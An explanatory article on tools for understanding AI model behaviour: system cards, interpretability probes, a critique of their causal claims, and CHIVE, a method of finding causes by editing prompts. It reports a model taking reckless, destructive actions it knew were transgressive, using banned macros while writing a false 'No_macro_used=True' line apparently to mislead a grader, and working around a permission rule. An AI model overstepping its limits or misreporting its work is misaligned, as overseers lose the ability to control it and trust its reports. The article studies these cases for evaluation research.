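This is a small problem for the shop with the returns policy, because its test questions can look exactly like real customers' questions. The more dangerous the behavior being tested, the harder it is to write a test that the model can't distinguish from real use, and the weaker the evidence a clean result provides.

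### How Anthropic uses these tools

Developers publish "system cards", reports on how they tested a model. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic says another card describes experiments with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders.

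NLAs were also part of the checks before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told not to use macros (small scripts that automate steps). It used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True`. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA described this line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about misleading one.

A skeptical reader might have drawn that conclusion from the false line alone. *Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen and his colleagues, makes a similar criticism of system cards in general. Most of their case studies don't include a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so readers usually can't tell how much the tool added.

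The same researchers also object that a claim about what a model believed often implies a claim about what it would have done had it believed something else. Anthropic once reported that a model considered its workaround for a permission rule legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the rule had it thought the workaround illegitimate, and reading activations doesn't establish this. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. It would be good if Anthropic, which employs three of the four researchers, followed this advice in its next system cards.

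### Training a model to predict its own answers

The CHIVE results can also serve as training data. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B transcripts of the models' own odd answers and trained them to answer "yes" or "no" to claims about edits, using roughly 37,000 to 40,000 claims per model.

The trained models then faced a different task. They saw one of their own answers to a prompt that contained a hint, and had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer. In half of the cases it would. The hint was either a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute or a suggested answer to an exam question. The accuracies below follow from the error rates in the paper:

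| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 predicting the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The untrained Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that its answer would change, and the larger model rarely did. Training helped in every case, although none of the training examples came from these hint tests. On new claims from CHIVE, both trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which hadn't trained on either model's behavior.

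When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models had apparently learned general facts about how the target behaves, rather than drawing on self-knowledge. Any similar model could learn these facts from the same record of inputs and outputs.

Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for a model's own explanations, and another study of the same two models found one for hints, so the question isn't settled. But the Llama result is good news for people outside the companies, because if a model has no special insight into its own answers, someone with a large enough record of a hosted model's behavior could train a different model to predict that behavior as well as the hosted model can.

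A yes-or-no prediction about an edit has limited use, because a user who has thought of the edit can just try it. It would be more useful for a model to name a cause that nobody had thought of, but in tests of their self-explanations, the trained models were still unreliable at this.

### What a user of a hosted model could repeat

None of CHIVE's four steps requires access to a model's internals, so a developer could run the whole procedure on a hosted model. She would have to pay for that model's answers as well as for Opus, the hosted model that did the investigating. Each case takes 330 to 480 answers, 30 for the original prompt and 30 for each of 10 to 15 edited versions.

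A user with one strange answer can run a much smaller test. She repeats the prompt ten times to see whether the strange behavior comes back. If it does, she changes one thing in the prompt and runs the new version ten times. Suppose the behavior appears in nine answers before the change and one after it. If the change had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur only about once in 900 such experiments.

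Editing the prompt can reveal causes that don't appear even in a model's raw reasoning. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and it mentioned in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. A user who can't see the reasoning loses little here, because the reasoning pointed to the wrong cause.

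Rare behavior is much harder to investigate this way. If something goes wrong in one answer out of 100, a batch of 30 will probably contain no example of it, whether or not an edit fixed the problem. CHIVE avoids such cases by requiring the behavior to occur at a rate of at least 30%.

People who use an app instead of an API can edit only their own messages, so they couldn't test whether something like the system prompt's line about being "direct, honest, and bold" caused the output.
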